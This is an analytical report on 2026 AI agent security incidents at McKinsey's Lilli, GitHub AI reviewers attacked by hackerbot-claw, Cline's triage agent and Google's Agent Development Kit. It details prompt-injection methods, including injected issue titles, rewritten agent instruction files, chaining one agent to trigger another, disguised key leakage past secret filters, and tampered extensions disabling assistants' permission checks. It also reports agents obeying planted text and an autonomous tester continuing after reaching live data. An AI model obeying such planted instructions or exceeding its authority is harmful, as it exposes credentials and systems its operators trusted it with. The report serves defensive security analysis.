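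These figures measure what the agent could reach. An agent can count the messages in a database without reading any of them, and Kiledjian complains that CodeWall blurs the distinction between what the agent could reach, what it opened and what it took. The message count is also a little high. At McKinsey's published rate of 500,000 prompts a month, each with one reply, Lilli would need almost four years to collect 46.5 million messages, but it launched in 2023. Usage may have grown since McKinsey published that rate, or the count may include records that are not conversation.

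A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*) that the agent had reached only a list of file names, and that the files themselves were stored elsewhere and were "never at risk". CodeWall says the list also gave download addresses, but it told the newspaper that the agent had, of its own accord, stopped trying to open files and reported the problem.

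McKinsey replied on 11 March with its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), which confirms the flaw and says the firm fixed it within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics company found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement doesn't mention employees' messages, user accounts or system prompts.

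The two accounts therefore conflict less than they seem to. Consultants discuss client work in Lilli, so an agent that read many of their messages would almost certainly have seen client information. The most likely explanation is that the agent counted the messages and read few, if any.

CodeWall's account implies that the agent read some employee identifiers, some search histories and at least part of the system prompts, since CodeWall describes the rules in those prompts. The agent was working from outside McKinsey's network, so any data it read left that network. This was exfiltration in the strict sense, though probably on a small scale.

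No account reports that the agent changed a prompt or any other existing record. CodeWall says it limited the test to verification and disrupted nothing. The agent's trial requests may have added a few stray entries to the saved searches, because that address was used to save searches.

CodeWall doesn't describe testing whether the agent could change data, for example by altering a harmless record and restoring it. A flaw in a command that saves searches lets an intruder rewrite prompts only if the database also accepts a second command in the same request, or offers some other way to change existing records, and Lilli's database account has permission to edit prompts. CodeWall says one command in one web request would have been enough. McKinsey has not publicly disputed this, but CodeWall is the only source for the claim.

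CodeWall had a commercial reason to make the case look as serious as possible. It sells this kind of testing, its post ends with an appeal for customers, and Price was its only employee at the time. When the company launched commercially in October, SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* presented the McKinsey intrusion as a demonstration of the product. But McKinsey confirmed that a flaw existed, and Price says McKinsey's staff read and amended the post before it was published.

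### Why a writable system prompt matters

If a system prompt is stored as a database record, changing that record changes the instructions for every later question that uses it, without any change to the program. D'Angelo points out that an attacker with this access doesn't need to trick the model the way a jailbreak does, because the surrounding system supplies the altered instructions.

An attacker who rewrites a system prompt reaches everyone who uses that part of the chatbot, whereas a poisoned email reaches only the people whose assistants read it. The model may also ignore instructions in an email, but a rewritten system prompt puts the attacker's text where the model normally receives its operator's instructions.

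Several later reports, including *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) from the Wharton business school's AI lab, say that the agent could have rewritten 95 system prompts. CodeWall's original figure counts prompts and model configurations together, so the number of prompts may be lower. This makes little difference to the danger, since rewriting one widely used prompt would be enough to do harm.

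A direct change to the database would also bypass McKinsey's normal checks, which apply to changes that staff make through the proper route. McKinsey's *Information Security Program Overview* (2025) describes code reviews and security tests before a product goes live, a set process for moving changes into the live system, and procedures for reversing them.

CodeWall suggests several uses for a rewritten prompt, including removing Lilli's restrictions and making it put confidential information into answers that consultants might paste into outside documents. The second use is rather roundabout, because an intruder who can edit the database can already read it. It would become useful only after McKinsey had fixed the original vulnerability, and the intruder would still need to obtain the documents.

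Distorted advice is the more serious possibility. Someone with a stake in a takeover could instruct Lilli to play down a particular risk, and consultants would tend to trust their own firm's tool. Nobody has tested how well this would work on Lilli. Its answers cite the underlying documents, so a careful consultant might notice that a summary doesn't match its source. An attacker who could also edit the stored passages could get around that check.

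Closing the 22 open addresses would have shut the attacker out of the database but left in place any prompt the attacker had rewritten. This is a form of persistence, which an attacker can also achieve through an agent's memory. An attacker could also disable Lilli by blanking its prompts, although staff would notice that quickly.

A few weeks later, CodeWall described a similar danger at another consultancy, BCG. *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* says that the agent reached the warehouse through an account with full write privileges, and that an attacker could have altered the data behind BCG's advice to clients. CodeWall again reports no alteration.

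### Whether a changed prompt leaves a trace

CodeWall also claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", because no file changes and no program behaves oddly. A tool that watches only files and running programs would indeed miss the modification, but other records could reveal it, if the company keeps them.

| Record | What it could show | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Web server log | A burst of failed requests to one address, with times and the sender's network address | It often omits the content of requests |
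| Database audit log | The command that changed the prompt | It may be switched off, and the command appears under Lilli's own account |
| Transaction log, which databases keep for recovery after a crash | That the record changed, and when | Databases often discard old entries within days |
| Backups | The earlier wording of the prompt | Somebody has to think of comparing them |
| Version history of prompts | A mismatch between the live prompt and the last approved version | A direct edit adds no new version, so somebody has to run the comparison |

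Kiledjian makes much the same point, calling CodeWall's claim too absolute because detection depends on audit logging, version control and monitoring. CodeWall makes a more defensible claim in the same post, that prompts "rarely have access controls, version history, or integrity monitoring". If that is right, many companies would miss the change because they lacked the tools to detect it.

Logs are also of limited use if the intruder can edit them. CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, about a third consultancy, describes an activity log stored inside the database that the agent had reached. The agent's account could read and write across 11 databases, and the log contained 36,869 login tokens for the platform's users. A record of changes is reliable only if it is stored where the application's own account cannot alter it.

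McKinsey has not said which of these records it keeps for Lilli. Its security overview mentions backups and records of security incidents, but not prompts. McKinsey's forensic finding of "no evidence" is strong if the investigators had a complete log of database commands, and much weaker if they had only web server logs. According to CodeWall, Lilli had been running for over two years, so an earlier intruder may have had plenty of time to use the same flaw. Wharton advises companies to ask after any such intrusion whether somebody altered the model's behaviour. McKinsey did not answer that question in its statement.

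### Whether a disclosure policy gives permission

McKinsey's disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report security flaws, is on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with independent researchers. Price told The Stack that following the policy counts "in our view" as explicit authorisation. He also said that when CodeWall reported the flaw, it asked McKinsey for safe harbour, a promise of protection from legal action. That may have been ordinary caution, but CodeWall would have had little need to ask if McKinsey had clearly given permission.

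Some disclosure policies permit testing and others only invite reports, so having a policy does not settle whether testing is authorised. The US health department's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* treats research as authorised if the researcher makes a good-faith effort to follow the rules. NCC Group, a security firm, says in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that the policy is "not an invitation to actively scan" its systems. Oliver Wyman, a consultancy like McKinsey, says in *Responsible Disclosure* that it does not allow active testing without prior written approval. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* urges companies to state clearly that they authorise good-faith research, since the law is uncertain. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* let each company set the scope.

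McKinsey's programme covers "designated" systems, according to Digital Health Insights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026). Kiledjian found no confirmation from CodeWall or independent reporters that Lilli was one of them, and argues that a disclosure policy is not blanket permission to go through a production database.

Even a policy that covered Lilli might not have allowed everything the agent did. MCC, an American foreign-aid agency, tells researchers to stop testing and notify it as soon as they discover exposed non-public data. The current version of BCG's *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use* requires researchers to stop testing a flaw once they have identified it, and withdraws safe harbour if they carry on. At McKinsey, the agent continued after live data appeared. It measured the database, used the second flaw to read search histories and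 documented 27 findings. CodeWall says this was the minimum needed to establish the scope and impact. Continuing would probably have broken rules like MCC's or BCG's, though McKinsey's may be more lenient.

McKinsey cooperated after the intrusion, but this doesn't mean it had given permission. Without evidence that its policy covered both the system and the conduct, the case is best graded as an incident. Such evidence would make the intrusion an authorised test, but wouldn't change what it shows about Lilli's weaknesses.

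### How incident registers classified the case

Two public registers list the event as an incident. Under both registers' criteria, access to internal data is enough, even if no prompt is rewritten and the chatbot gives no wrong answer.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, distinguishes incidents from issues. Its editor classed this case as an incident (*Incident 1412*) because the report alleges actual unauthorised access to a live system, with real data and prompts exposed, rather than an unexploited flaw. The entry rightly uses "reportedly" and "allegedly", since the only report attached to it is CodeWall's own post. An automatic classifier added labels including "AI" as the main cause and "intentional" as the intent, which obscure the fact that people at CodeWall chose to launch the agent.

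The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to collect and classify news reports. The OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* labels the case an "AI Incident" because one AI system attacked another and caused real harm. The explanation cites harm to property and a possible breach of confidentiality and intellectual property rights, but the harm types listed beneath are reputational and "human or fundamental rights". According to the summary, the breach compromised no client data, which is a stronger claim than McKinsey's own. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view.

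The AI Incident Database and OECD listings do not confirm CodeWall's figures or establish whether McKinsey had a legal duty to report the breach. Each listing also applies a single label to the whole event, although both registers' definitions distinguish between its parts. Under those definitions, reading the search histories was an incident, while the unused ability to rewrite Lilli's prompts was an "issue" for the AI Incident Database and a "hazard" for the OECD.

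## hackerbot-claw, February 2026: an attack on AI code reviewers that failed

In February 2026, an account on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, planted instructions for AI agents that review code and sort bug reports at two organisations. The account, hackerbot-claw, described itself as an AI agent. It was trying to persuade the other agents to act on its instructions, whereas the agent at McKinsey that month had reached a chatbot's instructions directly, through the database that stored them. The reviewing and sorting agents refused to follow the planted instructions, but hackerbot-claw was much more successful against ordinary software.

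### Automatic jobs on GitHub

Anyone with a GitHub account can propose a change to a public project by opening a pull request, or report a problem by opening an issue. Either can start a workflow, an automatic job the maintainers have set up, such as testing the proposed code or tidying its layout. Each job runs on a runner, usually a temporary computer, which often holds credentials such as a token for changing the project's files or a key for publishing new versions. If a carelessly written workflow runs a stranger's code on the runner, or pastes a stranger's text into a command, the stranger may be able to steal those credentials.

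AI agents now do some of these jobs, such as reviewing pull requests or passing new issues to the right team. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper for the monitoring company Datadog, counts more than 10,000 public workflows that use Anthropic's Claude Code this way. Like the building firm's email assistant, these agents read text from strangers and can act on it.

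### What the account did to ordinary projects

The fullest early account is *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026). Varun Sharma co-founded StepSecurity, which sells protection for workflows. Sharma says the campaign ran from 21 February to 2 March and lists seven target projects. Datadog later described an eighth.

| Project | Where the attacker put the commands or instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|
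| awesome-go | Code in a pull request | Code ran, and the attacker stole a token |
| Akri | A script in a pull request | Code ran |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | The name of a branch | Code probably ran |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | The name of a file | Code ran, and the attacker added a harmless commit |
| Trivy | A set-up step in a pull request | Code ran, and the attacker took over the project |
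| RustPython | The name of a branch | The command started but failed |
| ambient-code's platform | A file of instructions for AI agents | The AI reviewer refused |
| Datadog's datadog-agent | The text of two issues | The AI triage agent refused |

Sharma's updated overview says that the attacker ran code in at least six of the seven projects. The post also gives figures of four and five, apparently because Sharma kept adding to it during the campaign. The figure of five leaves out RustPython, where the runner began to run the hidden command but could not decode it. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026), a report for the security firm Pillar, counts only three of six projects. Its list ends on 28 February, before the attack on RustPython, and treats the Microsoft and Datadog cases as unconfirmed.

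Datadog's audit logs have since shown that the attacker pushed a branch and a commit, which confirms that the attacker's code ran there. At Microsoft, the main evidence that the code ran is a step that should have taken milliseconds but took more than two and a half minutes. The code therefore certainly ran in four projects, probably in a fifth and partly in a sixth.

The attacker made six attempts on awesome-go, a popular list of software, over 18 hours. The last one sent the workflow's token to an outside server. With that token, the attacker could change the project's code and merge pull requests until it expired about an hour later. Cohen could not establish whether anyone used the token.

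The attack did much more damage to Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security that thousands of organisations run on their own software. On 28 February, 19 minutes after the attacker's code ran in one of Trivy's workflows, someone used a stolen token to write directly to the project. The attacker then made the project private, put an empty one in its place and deleted 97 releases, which broke some of the usual ways of downloading the program.

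Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) acknowledges that Aqua missed some credentials when it replaced them on 1 March. On 19 March, more than two weeks after the original vulnerability was closed, attackers who still had access published a version of Trivy that stole passwords and keys from the machines it ran on.

### How the AI agents responded

The ambient-code project used Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to review pull requests. Before each review, the agent read a file of the project's standing instructions, much like a system prompt. The workflow took this file from the pull request author's copy of the project instead of the maintainers' copy. On 28 February, hackerbot-claw replaced the file's contents with instructions to deface the project's front page, commit the change and post a comment approving the pull request.

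According to Cohen, the agent identified the attack within 82 seconds and opened its review with a warning. Twelve minutes later the account tried again, this time presenting the instructions as the project's review policy. The agent recognised them again. Sharma quotes a sentence from its recorded reasoning: "I will not follow those instructions".

At Datadog, hackerbot-claw targeted a Claude agent that reads new issues and assigns each to a team. On 27 February the account opened two issues within 20 minutes. In one, it told the agent to put hackerbot-claw's label on every open issue, and in the other, to add an invented team to the file listing who is responsible for the code. In both, it asked for a short story about hackerbot-claw. The attacker had evidently studied the agent's system prompt, because the planted text mentioned specific safeguards in it. The agent refused both times.

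These were only attempts, because neither agent did what the attacker's text asked. The text did enter each model's input, which Brodt and colleagues would call an injection. The attacker obtained no credentials and changed no files, so neither agent was compromised under the conventional definition. Both agents also did their jobs properly, so neither was compromised under the behavioural definition from Allahbakhsh and colleagues. Ambient-code's agent gave hackerbot-claw only two code reviews, one of which cost the project $0.39, and the project's settings let anybody request a review.

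The account had run code in a different Datadog project about two hours before the triage agent first refused it. That was an incident, but not a compromise of an AI system, because the workflow the account exploited copied documentation files and involved no AI model.

Datadog had another AI system that uses a language model to screen pull requests for malicious code. It raised an alert 33 seconds after the first malicious pull request was opened, but by then the hidden command had already run and failed. The attacker opened a second pull request 18 minutes after the first. This one succeeded, but restrictions on what the workflow's token could change protected the project's main code.

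The campaign also targeted AI assistants on programmers' own computers. The attacker used access gained at Trivy to publish a tampered version of Trivy's extension for code editors. When a programmer opened a project, the extension tried to start five AI coding assistants with their permission checks switched off and with instructions to collect credentials and send them out. A later version changed the instructions to have the assistants post the results to the programmer's own GitHub account.

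The extension was available for about 34 hours, according to the blogger Stéphane Robert. Neither Robert nor Cohen found any public GitHub project of the kind the later version would have created. Publishing the extension counts as an incident, but there is no evidence that any assistant followed its instructions.

### Evidence that the attacker was an AI

The account's profile called it an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5, and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. Anybody can write such a description, and somebody looking for publicity has good reason to. (The donations never came, according to Cohen.)

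The account's speed is better evidence, but of automation in general rather than of a language model. Cohen found that the account uploaded its first change only 11 seconds after copying a project. A script can do that if somebody has prepared the change in advance. SC Media's *AI bot facilitates sweeping GitHub repository compromise* repeats a claim that the account scanned 47,391 projects, but ordinary software can do this too. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* mentions that the company's rule-based scanner had found the flaw in Trivy in November 2025.

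The way the attacks adapted is more suggestive. The account used a different technique for almost every project and reacted to results. At awesome-go, 11 minutes after the attacker's code first ran successfully, the account submitted a version that also stole the token. Either a language model or a competent person could have written that version.

Cohen also found signs that a person was involved. Somebody started the account's own workflow by hand ten times, in four sessions that fit the waking hours of someone in the Americas. About half an hour after the theft at Trivy, the account began updating its public profile every five hours instead of every 30 minutes, apparently to attract less attention. In the report's summary, Cohen calls it highly likely that the agent operated autonomously, but later concludes that a person chose the targets and used a language model as an "execution layer",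 which fits the evidence better.

The discovery of a second account makes it harder to believe that hackerbot-claw was an independent research agent. BoostSecurity found that a throwaway account, MegaGame10418, had attacked Trivy about five hours before hackerbot-claw's campaign began. The account used a well-known script for reading secrets from a runner's memory and probably stole the token then. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) suggests that hackerbot-claw only confirmed that the stolen token worked. One of Trivy's maintainers thinks the same attacker was probably behind both accounts. The malicious software released in March carried the name of TeamPCP, a known group of attackers, though Aqua warns that the label could be false.

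There is no record of the hackerbot-claw attack from the attacker's side. For the intrusion at Hugging Face, both OpenAI and the victim published detailed accounts, which Akamai, an internet security company, calls uncharacteristic of the industry. Anthropic also had an inside view of the campaign described in its *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, because the attackers were using its service. The company estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. But Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the framework that directed the model, and that this was the hardest part.

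The investigators of hackerbot-claw relied mainly on GitHub's records, traces on the internet and what the account published about itself. On that evidence, a language model probably wrote much of the attack code. It is doubtful that the model also chose the targets or directed the campaign, so hackerbot-claw cannot safely be called a machine actor.

### Cline: a triage agent that obeyed

A few weeks earlier, planted text had apparently worked on a very similar agent. Cline is an AI coding tool with about five million installations. In December 2025 its developers set up an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to respond to new issues, and anybody could start it by opening one. The workflow pasted the issue's title straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run any command on its runner.

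In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed how an attacker could exploit this. Khan wrote an issue title that looked like an error message and included an instruction for the agent to install a helper program containing Khan's code. In a test copy of the project, the agent installed the program every time.

The agent had no access to Cline's publishing keys, but its runner shared a cache (files GitHub stores to save time) with the workflow that published a test version of Cline every night. Code on the agent's runner could replace cached files with tampered ones. The nightly workflow would then load them and run the attacker's code on a machine that held the keys. This would be lateral movement from an AI agent to an ordinary release system.

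Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on 9 February. By then somebody had found Khan's test copy, which was public. On 28 January, an account named glthub-actions had opened an issue on the real Cline project. The issue was later deleted, but Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered its title, which closely resembled Khan's.

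Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of Khan's publication and began replacing its credentials. But Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes Cline's command-line program. On 17 February somebody used the token that was still valid to publish an unauthorised version of the program. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent.

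The practical damage was small. The attacker did not alter Cline's program, and a researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) rated the impact as low because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that Cline found no evidence of exposed user data. The attacker could just as easily have used the same token to distribute malicious software.

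According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the thief took the token. Khan found signs of a tampered cache in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February, a few days after the planted issue, and considers the triage agent the most obvious way in.

If that is right, an outsider compromised an AI agent in live use. The agent ran commands its owner had not allowed, and a credential left the system. The attacker kept access for eight days after the agent's removal but did not disable anything.

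There is no evidence that this attacker was an AI. The "agents" in Bargury's title are the triage agent, Cline and OpenClaw. Bargury believes that the account belonged to a bug hunter. In late January, glthub-actions and MegaGame10418 attacked the same test project at the software company New Relic. This is only weak evidence that they are connected, because people looking for such flaws seem to have used that project for practice.

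### Model, permissions or set-up

The ambient-code agent ran a newer model than the Cline agent, and newer models are generally harder to fool. Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker with 100 tries has a 21.7 per cent chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7 per cent chance against the older Sonnet 4.5. For Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the figure is 58.4 per cent after ten tries. These figures don't cover Sonnet 4.6, which ambient-code used, or Opus 4.5, which Cline used. Opening issues is free, so even a one-in-five chance of success would not deter an attacker.

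The planted texts also differed. hackerbot-claw asked for obvious vandalism, and at Datadog it told the agent to ignore every previous instruction, a familiar sign of an attack. The instruction in the Cline title was to do something developers do every day, and its author could copy wording that Khan had already tested. A fair comparison of the models would require giving both the same text.

The important difference between ambient-code's workflow and Cline's was the tools each gave its agent. ambient-code limited its agent to four commands, for viewing and commenting on pull requests and listing issues. If the planted instructions had fooled that agent, it could have posted the false approval but could not have changed any files. Cline's agent had a full command line, so a single mistake could give an attacker control of the runner. GitHub permissions do not explain the outcomes, because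 ambient-code's workflow had permission to change code, while Cline's could only read it.

The tool limits at ambient-code would have prevented most of the damage even if Claude had not detected the attack, so Sharma gives the model too much credit in calling its detection the only defence that held in the campaign. Datadog had also kept sensitive secrets out of its triage agent's reach. At Cline, however, the shared cache let an attacker who controlled a temporary machine reach the publishing keys. Once an agent obeyed, which depended on the model and the wording of the attack, its tools and set-up determined how much harm could follow.

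Both Cline and ambient-code let anyone on GitHub start their agents, a setting that Anthropic's documentation warns against. Restricting who can start an agent is sensible, but it may not be enough if one AI agent can start another, as happened with Google's Agent Development Kit.

Limiting an agent to a short list of tools can also leave a security gap. In a study published in June 2026, Microsoft found that Claude Code's file-reading tool could read the key that gave the agent access to its model. In a laboratory test, Microsoft got the agent to reveal the key by presenting the request as a compliance review. The agent gave the key in a slightly altered form, which GitHub's filter for leaked secrets did not recognise. Anthropic blocked this route on 5 May, six days after Microsoft reported it.

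Microsoft began the study after seeing planted instructions in public projects that used AI agents from several companies. In one case, the attacker hid the instructions in a comment that the model could read but that did not appear on the web page. In another, the instructions looked like a feature request. An AI bot working on a copy of a well-known documentation project followed them, added malicious code to a documentation page and prepared the change for a pull request. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to find out which instructions worked before trying them elsewhere. The study gives examples but no totals, so it does not show how common such attempts are or how often they succeed.

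Microsoft advises that no AI workflow should meet all three of what are essentially Willison's conditions for exfiltration, though it counts the ability to change things as well as external communication. Cline's agent met all three. Microsoft refers developers to GitHub's Agentic Workflows for safer designs. In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* described a prompt injection flaw that researchers at the security firm Noma had found in that product. An outsider could make the agent leak data from an organisation's private projects by posting an issue in its public one.

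## Google's Agent Development Kit, 2026: one AI agent sets off another

Google's Agent Development Kit is software for building AI agents, and Google develops its Python version in public on GitHub. In 2026 the project used several agents of its own. Some responded to anyone, while others accepted instructions only from people the project trusted. Dan Lisichkin's *I'll Just Call You* (2026), a report for the security firm Pillar, describes how a stranger could bypass this restriction by getting one agent to call another. Lisichkin found two flaws of this kind, and Google has fixed both.

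### Who could call which agent

One agent sorted incoming pull requests and ran when a stranger opened one. It had only three tools, which let it read, label and comment on a pull request. Judging by those tools alone, the worst a stranger could make it do was post an embarrassing comment.

Other agents, running Google's Gemini model, reviewed code or did whatever task a maintainer gave them. A maintainer started one by posting a comment that began with a set phrase. The workflow checked the commenting account's role and ignored comments from outsiders.

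The sorting agent posted its comments as adk-bot. Lisichkin noticed that this was an ordinary user account and that Google had made it a collaborator, a role that gives trusted people extra rights in a project. The sorting agent logged in with a personal access token, a long-lived credential that lets a program act as a user. GitHub normally prevents a workflow's comments from starting another workflow if they are posted with the temporary token it issues for each job. Comments from adk-bot counted as a user's, so they could start other workflows.

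An attack would take four steps:

1. An outsider opens a pull request whose description contains instructions for the sorting agent.
2. The sorting agent follows them and posts a comment as adk-bot, beginning with the set phrase.
3. The workflow finds that a collaborator posted the comment and starts the Gemini agent.
4. The Gemini agent treats the rest of the comment as its task.

Lisichkin tried this in a copy of the set-up, with a personal account in place of adk-bot. At first the sorting agent ignored the planted text. Its system prompt included an instruction to apply the project's rules for contributors, so Lisichkin rewrote the text to make posting the comment look like part of applying those rules, and the agent posted the comment. The Gemini agent then started and listed its tools. Lisichkin gives no success rate for the attack.

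The list included a command line, because a missing setting had left every command available to the agent. Lisichkin first thought the model had invented it, since the agent was supposed to use only a limited set of GitHub functions. Anyone who controlled the agent could run code on its runner and read the token there.

### The confused deputy

The sorting agent was what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

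Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. They could choose the file where it wrote its debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to update the company's billing file, which customers could not change. A customer who gave the billing file's name could make the compiler overwrite the bills. According to lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, the access check succeeded because the compiler was allowed to write to that file. Nothing checked whether the customer was allowed to.

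The comment passed Google's check for the same reason, since adk-bot really was a collaborator. The workflow could identify the account that posted the comment, but not whose idea it was. The Gemini agent then became a second confused deputy, since it would use its own token on behalf of someone with no right to use it.

The problem is harder to fix in an AI agent than in a compiler. A customer could misuse Tymshare's compiler only through the file name they entered, and a programmer could add a check there. A language model may follow an instruction in any text it reads, however the attacker words it.

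Under one proposed design rule, untrusted text that an agent has read must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Willison discusses the rule and notes that a Google paper on agent security avoids committing to it. The sorting agent's comments on pull requests could have serious consequences because another workflow treated certain comments as commands. Such comments are usually harmless, so anyone who assessed the agent by its list of tools alone would have missed this risk and might have thought the agent complied with the rule.

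### Access without a stolen password

By the time the Gemini agent starts, the outsider has stolen nothing. The sorting agent still holds adk-bot's token and has used it for its normal purpose, posting a comment. The project also permits every step: strangers may open pull requests, adk-bot may comment, and collaborators may call the Gemini agent. One could therefore argue that no unauthorised access has occurred yet.

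The argument fails because Google gave the last permission to collaborators, and the person whose instructions the Gemini agent is following is not a collaborator, even if no password was stolen. The workflow's role check is good evidence that Google had not given strangers permission. The building firm's email assistant is a harder case, because the firm may never have considered whether a supplier's email should be able to start a search of its files.

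Unauthorised access would therefore begin when the Gemini agent took up the outsider's task, before anyone read its token. This is privilege escalation in the traditional sense, in which someone gains abilities that a system reserves for more trusted accounts. Brodt and colleagues use the term differently.

It is less clear whether the unauthorised access begins one step earlier, when the sorting agent posts a stranger's words. Google wanted strangers to use that agent, but presumably not to write its comments. If the comment triggers nothing else, the case is much like the harmless rhyme about cheese.

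### What each flaw exposed

The first flaw exposed the temporary token for the Gemini agent's job. With that token, an attacker could edit anyone's issues and comments, change labels, and submit or dismiss pull request reviews, but could not change the project's code.

Lisichkin worked out how an attacker could use these rights. The attacker submits a pull request that mixes a genuine improvement with malicious code, and waits until someone on the project asks a colleague to review it. The attacker then opens a second pull request containing the planted text, which causes the Gemini agent to edit the review request so that it appears to ask for an automatic review, post an approval under the name of GitHub's own bot, and cancel the human review. The next maintainer would see a plausible record of a review, although none had taken place.

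Lisichkin staged this with two test accounts. The forged approval was realistic because the same bot had already approved changes in Google's live project. But a maintainer would still have needed to merge the code, and nobody tested whether one would be fooled. GitHub also marks edited comments and keeps their earlier wording, so a suspicious maintainer could have spotted the forgery.

The second was in a pair of agents that Google added soon after Lisichkin found the first flaw. One analysed issues and pull requests from outsiders. The other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted account asked for it in a comment. The analysing agent also posted as adk-bot, so a stranger could again use one agent to call the other. Google had restricted the commands these agents could run, but Lisichkin found three ways around the restriction.

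This time the runner held a Google API key, a key to a Google Cloud account and adk-bot's personal access token. Unlike a job's temporary token, such credentials generally work until they expire or someone revokes them, so a thief might have kept access after Google closed the flaw, which would have been persistence.

Lisichkin could not see from outside how much access these credentials gave. The workflow's settings listed permission to change code, but that applied only to the temporary token, which this workflow did not use. Lisichkin found no public evidence that the personal token could change the project's main code. Pillar nevertheless told Google in July that the token was still "broadly scoped". Google later confirmed that the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for running AI models, within a cloud project set aside for managing GitHub.

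Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes another Google case, in which Pillar did establish what a cloud credential could do. The attack began with text planted in a GitHub issue and ended with Editor access to a cloud project, which lets the holder change most of what the project contains.

| | First flaw | Second flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to Google | 2 June 2026 | 5 June 2026 |
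| Agent open to strangers | Sorted pull requests | Analysed issues and pull requests |
| Restricted agent | Reviewed code or did a set task | Wrote code to fix issues |
| Credentials exposed | A temporary token | The token for adk-bot and two Google keys |
| What they allowed | Changing comments, labels and reviews | Unclear for the token; the cloud key reached Vertex AI |
| Reward | None, but public credit | Undecided on 3 August 2026 |

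An attacker exploiting the second flaw may not have needed the second agent. Lisichkin reports that the first agent, which did the analysis, already ran with adk-bot's token and the cloud credentials, and that the same script controlled both agents. An outsider could probably have taken the credentials directly from the first agent's runner. If so, the second flaw is more like the one at Cline, where a single agent followed strangers' instructions and could run commands, than like Lisichkin's first finding.

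### Demonstration or incident

Both findings are best graded as demonstrations. Lisichkin tested the first attack in a copy of Google's workflows. It is unclear from the report where Pillar recorded its video of the second, which ends with a personal access token arriving at the attacker's server. That token was probably not Google's. Lisichkin believes that Google's token was of GitHub's older type, but anyone holding a token of that type can look up what it permits, so someone who had Google's would not have needed to guess.

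But parts of the first attack had already worked on the live project. Another researcher had made Google's own sorting agent post a marker phrase, which showed that outsiders could influence what adk-bot posted. Pillar also gave Google a log of injection attempts by other people. There is no report that any of them got adk-bot to call a restricted agent, and PointGuard AI's *Google ADK Lets Low-Trust Agents Influence Privileged Automation* records no confirmed attack in production.

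How closely the copy matches the real agent also matters. For *My Agentic Trust Issues* (2026), an earlier report on a Google project, Pillar Security loosened the agent's system prompt before the test to show what would follow once an agent obeyed an attacker. The Agent Development Kit test is better evidence that Google's agent would have obeyed, because Lisichkin had to work around the sorting agent's instructions.

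Pillar calls its finding the first practical case of one agent exploiting another "in a real production environment". Google was using the vulnerable set-up in production, but Pillar carried out the attack in its own laboratory. Lisichkin's poster abstract for the hackers' conference DEF CON, also titled *I'll just call you*, describes the finding as "one of the first documented" paths of its kind towards a potential compromise, a more modest claim that is much easier to defend.

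The general idea was already known. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' *From Thinker to Society*, a survey from March 2026, lists confused deputy attacks among the threats to agents that use tools, and separately lists harmful instructions that spread between agents. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how one agent's public description can carry instructions that manipulate another agent. Pillar's contribution was to find such a path in a large company's working project, where a combination of ordinary decisions had created it.

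The OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* lists the case as an incident, on the grounds that the harm is "not merely potential but demonstrated". But Lisichkin showed only that harm could occur, so the OECD's own category of "hazard" would fit better.

### Why Google fixed the flaw and paid nothing

On 9 July the panel for Google's programme that rewards reports of flaws in its open-source software decided that the first flaw did not qualify for money, but it credited Pillar's researchers on a page of honourable mentions. The panel accepted that an attacker could steal the token and tamper with a pull request. But a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious code, and Google does not pay for software supply-chain attacks that depend on deceiving a person, although it had made the project more secure anyway.

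Google also judged the second flaw less serious than Pillar had suggested, because code passes through another internal import and review before it reaches Google's codebase. The affected workflows were gone by 2 July, and Google confirmed the fix on 21 July. It had not decided on a reward when Pillar published its report on 3 August.

Google's threshold for the first flaw was essentially whether an attacker could get malicious code into the software without a person's help. The attack in *My Agentic Trust Issues* met it, at least in Pillar's copy, where the researchers used the attack to add code to the main branch. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide which reports deserve money, but an attack that falls well short of it can still compromise a system. If carried out on the live project, the first attack would have let an outsider control a restricted agent and take a credential,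 even if no maintainer ever merged the code.

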